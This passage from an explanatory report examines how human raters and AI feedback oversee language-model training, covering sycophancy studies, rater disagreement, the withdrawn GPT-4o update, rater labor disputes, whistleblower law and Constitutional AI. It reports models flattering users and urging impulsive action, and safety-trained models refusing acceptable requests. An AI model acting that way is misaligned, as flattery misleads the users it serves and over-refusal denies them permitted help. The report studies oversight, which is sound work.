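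People have a further reason to like flattery when they are its target. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies 9 percent higher in quality than replies that didn't flatter them, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) trusted an "objective" AI less than an ordinary one and gave it a lower average satisfaction rating (3.76 versus 4.41).

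These participants were users. Paid raters who read somebody else's conversation should find flattery easier to recognize, and newer evidence gives some support to this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, had an AI model score how agreeable replies were in three sets of comparisons and judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

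| Comparisons | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | The site's users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When a user was wrong about something like a quarrel with a friend, voters on Chatbot Arena clearly favored replies that took the user's side. The crowdworkers favored such replies only slightly, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable reply. The three datasets contain different prompts and replies, so we can't conclude from the table that being paid, or being an outsider, made people more critical. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of annotators matter. They also warn that rewarding agreement, even when it is justified, can teach a model to associate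 agreement in general with reward.

Raters may not be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three measures of flattery after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their flattery scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Across the nine combinations of model and measure, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

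This makes human preferences seem less to blame for the flattery, but it doesn't suggest they are an effective check on it. Preference training is supposed to use judgments about good and bad replies to correct what the model learned earlier. If those judgments had consistently penalized flattery, the scores should have dropped. Sharma and colleagues had already made this point about Anthropic's Claude 2. Yang and colleagues tested stages of training rather than raters, so their results don't show whether careful people would have spotted the flattery if a developer had asked them to look for it. Data workers also write example answers for some models, as Katya did, so some of the flattery from the earlier stage could have come from them.

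### How far specialists agree

A developer can hire raters who know more. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians judged whether chatbots' replies met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalyzed 60,896 of these judgments, by 186 physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). A case was one reply judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

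The physicians agreed on more than three-quarters of the cases, but chance alone would produce about 65 percent agreement because they judged that the reply met the criterion 77 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore just under 0.4, a little below what OpenAI's screened labelers probably achieved on general replies in 2022. The physicians disagreed most, in 30 percent of cases, on criteria about seeking more context, the medical counterpart of asking how much the user can afford to lose.

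A vendor couldn't fix this disagreement by removing physicians whose verdicts were unusual. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. More than 80 percent of the variation depended on the particular case, in ways that neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the reply predicted well.

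The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies, and split on the borderline ones. This is partly by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the same physicians' votes. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. If a user asks about a drug without mentioning a kidney disease, two good physicians may make different assumptions about the patient. Supplying such details might help, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

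Specialists agree even less when they judge research. In *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship program, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance.

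The discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Baig and colleagues compared researchers who had talked to different partners and found that they agreed 49 percent of the time afterward. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgments the researcher reported making with strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers agree with the benchmark's labels on these pairs 77 percent of the time. A stricter method that used only researchers who had scored both proposals gave 83 percent, but covered just 50 pairs. The 77 percent figure therefore applies only to the clearest cases, and agreement on an ordinary pair is much lower.

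Some of the disagreement had simple causes. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23 percent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and more careful reading won't settle those. Ten people are a small sample, but *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports something similar for scientific proposals in general. Two experts' scores on 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56, so one expert's scores account for less than a third of the variation in the other's.

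Specialists could still be useful as a group despite low agreement. If one proposal in every pair were better and researchers erred independently, 53 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 62 percent of the time. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of 101 such researchers would then pick the better proposal more than 99 percent of the time, though few developers could find that many to read one proposal. But 53 percent is so close to 50 that each researcher's accuracy could also be near chance. And if the researchers disagree because they expect different things from future AI, a majority would only show which expectation is more popular.

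### Raters with AI assistants

Developers can also give raters an AI model that looks for faults. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that it trained to critique computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The researchers then compared how many of these bugs other contractors found with how many AI critics found.

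Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program, so a five-minute time limit can't explain the bugs they missed. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and some bugs were difficult. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models, but that these contractors were representative of the ones OpenAI used.

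The AI critics also reported many bugs that didn't exist, and some that were trivial. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They made fewer false claims than the AI alone, but more than contractors working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique might have led some contractors to see a problem. Still,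 hundreds of answers that a contractor had rated flawless, and that OpenAI was training on, turned out to have serious faults.

In a Google DeepMind study of what kind of help works best, Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Alone, it judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time.

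The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On those 280 sentences, individual raters performed as follows:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 84–86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
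| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and reasoning. They also did so when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score, even though the score was fairly accurate and the researchers had warned them that the verdict could be wrong. Search results and quotations, which gave raters evidence without a conclusion, were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

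Over-reliance on a shared assistant also weakens the case for a large workforce. If 101 raters read the same mistaken verdict and most of them accept it, their votes contain little more information than the assistant's own. McAleese and colleagues similarly caution that AI critics may remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent new ones.

The best system that Jain and colleagues tested used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who had seen the quotations. It was right 91.3 percent of the time, more often than people or the AI alone. However, the AI made about 236 mistakes in the whole set, and by the study's figures around 125 of them were in sentences where its confidence was high. No person would check those sentences in this system, so more than half of the AI's errors would go unreviewed.

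In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate. A vendor that replaces its raters every few months may therefore lose as much accuracy as a good assistant would add.

### Which faults get through

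Raters reliably catch faults that make a reply look bad to an ordinary attentive reader. They notice when an argument contradicts itself, a program fails the first test, or medical advice is plainly good or dangerous. They can also recognize openly harmful answers, as the reward model trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons suggests. The jury theorem roughly applies to these faults because each rater is usually right and raters' mistakes are largely independent.

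Careful raters are unreliable when a fault makes a reply look as good as a sound one, or better. Nearly every rater will mark down the letter to the brother if it gets his name wrong, but many will give it credit for detail if it says that most family restaurants are profitable within a year and cites a study that doesn't exist. For similar reasons, raters have trouble catching persuasive agreement with an uncommon misconception, a subtle bug in working code, or a promising research plan that won't succeed. Specialists catch more of these faults, but the studies of physicians and safety researchers suggest that they often disagree about the less obvious ones.

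Successful rating also leaves a model with faults that are harder to catch. Suppose a model has 100 recurring faults, and raters have a 90 percent chance of recognizing each of 80 of them but only a 10 percent chance of recognizing each of the other 20. If training removes every fault they recognize, the first round removes about 74. Of the 26 that remain, 18 are the hard kind, so equally careful raters would catch only about 35 percent in the second round. In the third they would catch about 14 percent of what remained, or two faults, and the model could look almost faultless with about 15 left. Real raters don't run out of work this quickly, because new abilities bring new obvious mistakes. But a drop in reported faults can mean either that the model has become sound or that raters can't see the faults it still has.

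The task may also get harder as models improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a UK AI Security Institute report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could deteriorate. A developer can measure how much its own raters miss by planting different kinds of known faults in ordinary replies, as OpenAI did with code. If raters caught 95 percent of the rude letters and 30 percent of the invented studies, the developer would know that a good rating is strong evidence that the model is polite but much weaker evidence that it is honest.

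## Can a worker's objection stop or change a model?

A rater who spots the invented study in the letter to the brother can give the letter a low score, and if most raters do the same, training will make such letters rarer. The developer asked for that kind of correction, but an objection goes further. A worker might think that the guidelines reward the wrong thing, that the model encourages risky plans in general, or that the company shouldn't release it yet. Whether such an objection has any effect depends on who hears it and what that person can do about it.

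### Where an objection goes

A low rating is the easiest way for a worker to object, but the developer may not recognize it as an objection. A rater who marks down a reply for following a rule that seems wrong gives the same score as a rater who thinks the reply broke the rule. If only one rater in twenty objects to the rule, the developer will probably treat those scores as noise.

A worker can explain an objection in a written comment, but somebody has to read it. If 10,000 contractors each wrote five comments a day, the developer would need more than a hundred full-time readers, each reading one comment a minute for eight hours. The developer would more likely use software to summarize the comments, and the summary could easily leave out an unusual one.

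Workers can take a question to a supervisor, who usually works for the vendor. The supervisor can explain the guidelines but can't change them, and may not want to tell a customer that its instructions are mistaken. Even asking can be difficult. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic had to be 97 percent accurate, but the company forbade them to ask each other too many questions.

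Some contractors have a more direct route to the developer. Those on OpenAI's Project Lily must escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns. An escalated conversation is evidence about only one case, and someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether it justifies changing the model. As a last resort, a worker can complain in public, but may break a confidentiality agreement and lose the job by doing so.

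The people who can hold back a release are far removed from rating work. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and let staff report suspected breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 referred only to an appropriate governance body within the company. The Anthropic and Google documents deal with severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they are unlikely to cover a model that is too encouraging about restaurants. A rater at a vendor would normally have to get an objection past the vendor and the developer's project team before it reached any of these people.

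### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even people inside an AI company, who have far better access than any rater, can fail to stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with a GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

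OpenAI's engineers ran the new model on sets of test prompts before its release, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test at this stage tracked sycophancy. In-house experts also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

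OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

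OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The decision-makers therefore had to weigh a vague feeling, rather than a clear warning, against favorable numbers.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, although the user trial also recorded human judgment. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model should do well in such a trial, and adding users would have measured their approval more precisely without making it better evidence that the model was sound. If 53 percent of 10,000 users had preferred the new version, the margin of error would have been about one percentage point, which would look much more solid than unease among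 a few testers even though it measured only approval.

The testers came close to meeting the four conditions for effective oversight. They had used the finished model at length, they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, and they presumably wanted the model to behave well. But they couldn't stop the launch. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. That promise should give the testers' unease more weight, though OpenAI didn't give them a veto.

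The testers in OpenAI's account were experienced model designers on its own staff, so the account is only indirect evidence about contractors. OpenAI overruled those testers, and it would probably also overrule one contractor with a bad feeling about the model. But contractors produce numbers, and OpenAI trusted the numbers it had. If several hundred contractors had scored the update for flattery and found it much worse than the old version, OpenAI would have had figures on both sides. Project Lily now collects judgments of roughly this kind. Contractors' combined scores might therefore have more effect than an expert's remark, provided that someone at OpenAI asks for them.

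### The dispute at GlobalLogic

The best-known recent dispute among Google's raters was about pay and job security, not how Gemini behaved. But raters who objected to the model would use the same channels and risk the same jobs.

Ricardo Levario, a former teacher, led a team of GlobalLogic "super raters", most of whom had advanced degrees. On January 21, 2025, he and other members of the Alphabet Workers Union used the company's chat channels to send a survey about pay and conditions to about 1,800 coworkers. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of social channels during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films, food and pets, but said pay and benefits weren't suitable topics to share with everyone.

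The next day, Levario sent a whistleblower complaint about GlobalLogic to its parent company, Hitachi. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic's own head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job.

GlobalLogic fired at least two more people. Michael Bailey had recorded a disciplinary meeting, with consent, and shared the recording in a private chat for union members, where a company team leader found it. Another worker had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union. The campaign continued. Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, and in April workers published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security.

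The union took Levario's case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to act together. Eidelson (2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*) reported that the union accused GlobalLogic of banning talk about wages while allowing other topics unrelated to work. US law protects talk about wages even where there is no recognized union. However, the complaint is one side's account, and an employer may sometimes restrict conversation during working hours. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

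The case moved slowly. The NLRB's docket, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), lists an amended complaint in May 2025 and showed the case still open that December. For part of 2025 the board had too few members to rule on anything, but it now has enough again, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. The Star's *Google promises not to muzzle staff on pay, settling labour case* (2021) describes an earlier complaint by the same union, which Google settled by agreeing to post a notice at a South Carolina data center promising not to discipline workers for discussing pay. If Levario wins, the board can order GlobalLogic to rehire him with back pay and change its policy, but it can't award punitive damages. The case doesn't concern what raters may say about Gemini.

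In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, most of them at GlobalLogic. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) relays three explanations from a WIRED investigation. Andrew Lauzon, the union member who described raters being told to ask Gemini, said the only reason the company gave him was a "ramp-down on the project". Many workers believed the layoffs were retaliation for raising concerns about pay and conditions. Others feared they had trained their replacement, because internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was developing an AI system to do the rating.

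The number of raters had been falling before August, from about 1,800 in January to about 1,400 in May, which supports the company's explanation. Automation could also have contributed, since it would reduce Google's need for raters. But a shrinking company still has to choose whom to dismiss, so a real ramp-down could also be an opportunity to remove workers it saw as troublemakers. The best evidence would be the share of union members among those who left and those who stayed. If a fifth of all raters belonged to the union but half of the dismissed raters did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Neither side has published these figures.

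Whatever the company's motive, raters noticed what happened to people who spoke up. Pavithran's *Google mass layoff* quotes one rater, under the name Alex, as saying "we're afraid that if we talk, we're going to get fired or laid off." Someone afraid to talk about pay will probably also hesitate to tell a supervisor that the guidelines are making Gemini worse.

Google says that Hitachi or its subcontractors employ the raters and are responsible for their working conditions, although it audits its suppliers. But some of those conditions affect the ratings Google receives. A rater who thinks five minutes is too short to check medical advice can complain to GlobalLogic, which has a contract to fulfill, but cannot complain to Google as an employer.

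US labor law may eventually change this. According to Bloomberg's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026), the NLRB ruled in April 2026 that Google and another vendor, Accenture Flex, jointly employed a group of writers and design analysts and had to bargain with their union. Google can now contest the ruling in court. The GlobalLogic complaint names only GlobalLogic and Hitachi as joint employers, so it wouldn't by itself require Google to bargain. Shannon Wait, a union organizer, estimates that Google uses seven to ten contractors for its AI work, and the raters at each would probably have to bargain separately.

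### What company staff can do

Developers' own employees find it easier to be heard. In April 2026, hundreds of AI researchers at Google signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to Fortune (2026), and some criticized it in the press.

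Staff at Google DeepMind also asked the company to recognize two unions. Their demands included an independent ethics body and each employee's right to refuse projects on moral grounds. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported in December that about 1,200 people in the London office would soon vote on a union. Steinhorn described the managers as "timid" about opposing it, quite unlike Levario's experience.

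The DeepMind staff also want Google to restore its promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google published this promise after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon project, and removed it from its website in February 2025. So staff protests changed company policy for more than six years, but staff couldn't prevent Google from reversing the change.

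Unlike raters, these employees work directly for the company that makes the decision, can find each other easily, and would be hard to replace if hundreds left at once. When some researchers at AI companies resigned publicly in 2026, reporters took an interest in their reasons. A contractor who leaves Mercor in protest is one of more than five million people registered there.

The Google protests were about who may use the models, and a right to refuse projects would let employees control their own work but not what others build. The protests show that employees with enough numbers and status can get a hearing, but are weak evidence that staff can change a model's values.

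### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws make it safer for some workers to report concerns. California's SB 53 regulates developers of the most advanced models and protects all their employees who report a breach of the act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It also protects a smaller group of "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report catastrophic risks, even if no law has been broken. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee.

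The largest developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company and update them every month on the status of their report, according to Tech Policy Press. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) adds that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries, except of reports that accuse them, and that covered employees can sue if the company retaliates.

Most data workers have no such line. Legislators' changes to the bill included "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections," according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That excludes freelancers on a platform like Mercor's. Some GlobalLogic raters are employees, but of a vendor, and few are likely to have a formal role in managing catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that any member of the public can report a critical safety incident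 to the state, so raters can too, but reporting doesn't in itself protect them from losing their work.

The act also sets a very high threshold for a catastrophe. An earlier analysis for the California Legislature described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages thousands of people to make slightly worse decisions might never meet that threshold, so even a covered employee who objected to another update like GPT-4o's might not be protected.

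New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The May 2025 version of the bill would have protected whistleblowers who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker version, which the law firm Fisher Phillips says will cover only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Raters in New York may find the state's general whistleblower law more useful. It covers independent contractors and former employees, and it no longer requires that the employer actually broke the law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Employers Must Prepare for Strengthened Whistleblower Protections* (2021).

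The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a broader group of people than SB 53 does, including self-employed people and anyone working under the direction of a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. The AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the act. A rater at a vendor in Barcelona could therefore have protection that SB 53 doesn't give a freelance rater in California. But the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and a guideline that makes a chatbot too agreeable may be legal. Many raters also work in countries such as Kenya or the Philippines, where European law is unlikely to help much against a local employer.

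### Feeling responsible without a real choice

Workers who expect their objections to change nothing may eventually stop feeling responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when they have fewer options. One of the researchers, Sarah Sterz, also led the work on the four conditions for effective oversight.

The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone. In each one the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. One group could choose from all six, and the others from four, two or one, because the interface grayed out the rest as unsafe, supposedly on the advice of an AI system. The last flight always ended in a crash, after which participants rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

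People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and less like they had caused the crash. People with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly. The number of actions didn't affect how responsible participants thought the AI's developer was, so people with one action felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

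Raters who compare two replies are most like the people who had two actions to choose from, so they might feel about as responsible as someone with much more freedom. But two options aren't always a real choice, for instance when a contractor objects to both of Copilot's edits. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices like this. If a developer did, raters could feel responsible for a model they can't change, which would make agency laundering easier.

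The experiment is limited because the participants were novices, the drone was simulated, and nobody was hurt. An operator also sees the drone crash within seconds, while a rater may never learn what a choice led to. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, but didn't test whether those who felt less responsible also objected less. The contractor who told Cox about choosing bad answers on purpose doubted that it mattered, which suggests a link, but that is only one person.

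### Reports that did change something

Data workers have won changes to their own conditions. When Anthropic's crowdworkers reported in 2022 that some models were slow, the company paid them more. A year later, thousands of Google contractors got a raise after the Alphabet Workers Union protested (Alba, 2023, *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*). When Rachael Sawyer refused to sign a waiver saying that her work with violent material could harm her mental health, GlobalLogic apparently let the matter drop, but it didn't change the work.

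Workers' reports have changed models when the developer asked for such reports, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers picked out harmful replies for its 2022 study. This was a real achievement by the workers as a group, and none of them needed special power. But Anthropic wanted a less harmful model, so the workers weren't trying to overrule it.

Other cases are harder to assess. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* describes a GlobalLogic rater who worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer and imagined a newly diagnosed patient sitting in a car and "googling what I'm editing". Her corrections may have helped such a patient, but Google says that ratings don't directly affect its models. She was also editing answers, and Google's statement may not cover edits.

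There is no well-documented public case in which a data worker's objection delayed a release or made a developer reverse a guideline it wanted to keep. This may be partly because successful objections get less publicity. Reporters hear about firings, but a developer that fixes a rule after a contractor's comment has little reason to announce it, and the contractor may not be allowed to. So the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that individual objections never work.

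The lack of any publicly announced rule letting raters hold back an unsafe model suggests that workers have no formal power to stop a release. Developers like to point to the human judgment behind their models, so a company with such a rule would probably have publicized it.

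## Where does human control lie when AI does the rating?

A developer can also have an AI model choose between the two letters to the brother. The model works faster than any rater, never leaks the client's name, and applies new guidelines as soon as someone pastes them in. People still write the guidelines, pick the model that applies them, and decide what to do with its ratings, but far fewer people take part.

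### From principle to reward

This use of AI feedback goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for which replies were harmful. The researchers started with a model that had been trained on human feedback to be helpful and often went along with harmful requests. When someone asked it for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers had the model criticize its reply in light of a written principle and then rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, they trained a fresh model to imitate the rewrites.

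In the second stage, a model did the rating in place of a human. The newly trained model wrote two replies to a provocative prompt. A separate feedback model then received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both replies and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability that the feedback model gave to each answer, trained a reward model on these probabilities, and then followed the usual RLHF procedure.

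Researchers mixed 182,831 AI comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. So AI made 57 percent of the comparisons, including all of those about harm.

The researchers still made choices that mattered more than any single rating. In one version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, which made it almost certain of nearly every answer. The resulting chatbot's responses were too extreme, so the researchers capped the probability the model could give any answer at 60 percent. This is like recording even a unanimous vote by human raters as 60 to 40.

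The researchers could also change the rules without collecting new human ratings. Some versions of the chatbot became too harsh, or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the rules to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but someone still had to read the replies to notice the problem.

Crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots and preferred the new one to a chatbot trained on human judgments of harm. The test somewhat favored AI feedback, though. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that engaged with a request over evasive ones. They had not told the crowdworkers whose judgments trained the older chatbot to do the same.

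Bai and colleagues chose the 16 principles in a way they call "fairly ad hoc", and thought a larger group should eventually rewrite them. They also warned that the method might obscure how decisions are made.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle like "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) made this criticism of Anthropic's method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, and had seen the same problem with human raters. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, some raters ranking replies about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. Mu and colleagues explain that when instructions have gaps, raters may have to fill them with their own biases, and that fixing the result often means paying for new ratings.

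Their alternative breaks a safety policy into short statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as that it contains an apology or that it criticizes the user's morals. An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the developer adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. The researchers first ranked the kinds of reply from best to worst. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal came first, a judgmental one came lower, and a reply with forbidden content came last. A model wrote examples of each kind, and the researchers then used a computer to find weights that ranked the examples in that order. The only human labels they needed were their own judgments of 518 replies, which they used to improve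 the grader's instructions. The largest grader they tried was right about 94 percent of the time, and the smallest 44 percent.

They compared this with a model trained on safety ratings from experienced human raters. The researchers then judged the replies themselves, without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Replies without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
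|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness ratings | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues concluded that rule-based rewards work better, because their overall measure gives equal weight to both columns. A developer that cared most about preventing forbidden content might prefer the human ratings. On unsafe requests from real users, two automated moderation tools flagged 4 to 5 percent of the rule-trained model's replies, compared with about 1 percent for the model trained on human ratings.

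The raters were only partly responsible for the excess refusals. After the first training run on their ratings, the model refused every acceptable request in the test. The researchers traced this to a shortage of low-rated refusals in the data, which they had to fix.

In this experiment, a few OpenAI researchers turned the safety policy into rules, checked the grader and judged the results. Raters influenced only what counted as helpful. The paper assumes that the "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and doesn't cover who should write it.

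### Who writes the principles now

Anthropic has since moved away from lists of principles. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model Claude, which is 84 pages long according to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it "the final authority" on how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude uses it to write practice conversations, produce replies that fit its values, and rank possible replies. All of these can help train later versions, so some of the ratings that shape a new Claude come from an older one.

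The lead authors of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, introduces Askell, a philosopher, as the head of the team that shapes Claude's character. The constitution's title page also credits three other people by name, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on the document. In 2023, Anthropic also tried drawing up 75 principles from the suggestions and votes of about 1,000 Americans.

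The constitution gives reasons on both sides of the restaurant request. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide "things within their own life and purview", though it may voice concerns. They also want it to consider the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Either letter could satisfy these aims, so the model that ranks them has to decide how much each consideration counts.

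Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully, which leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. An article co-written by the legal scholar Yuval Shany finds that Claude's constitution consists mostly of standards, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Askell and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, and admit that it makes Claude's behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. They worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking.

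Askell and colleagues expect to revise Claude's constitution, perhaps in important ways, but Anthropic decides how. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like the company to commit to always consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to publicly announcing if it overrides either of them. Askell and colleagues already promise to explain their reasoning to Claude and to look for ways it can flag disagreement.

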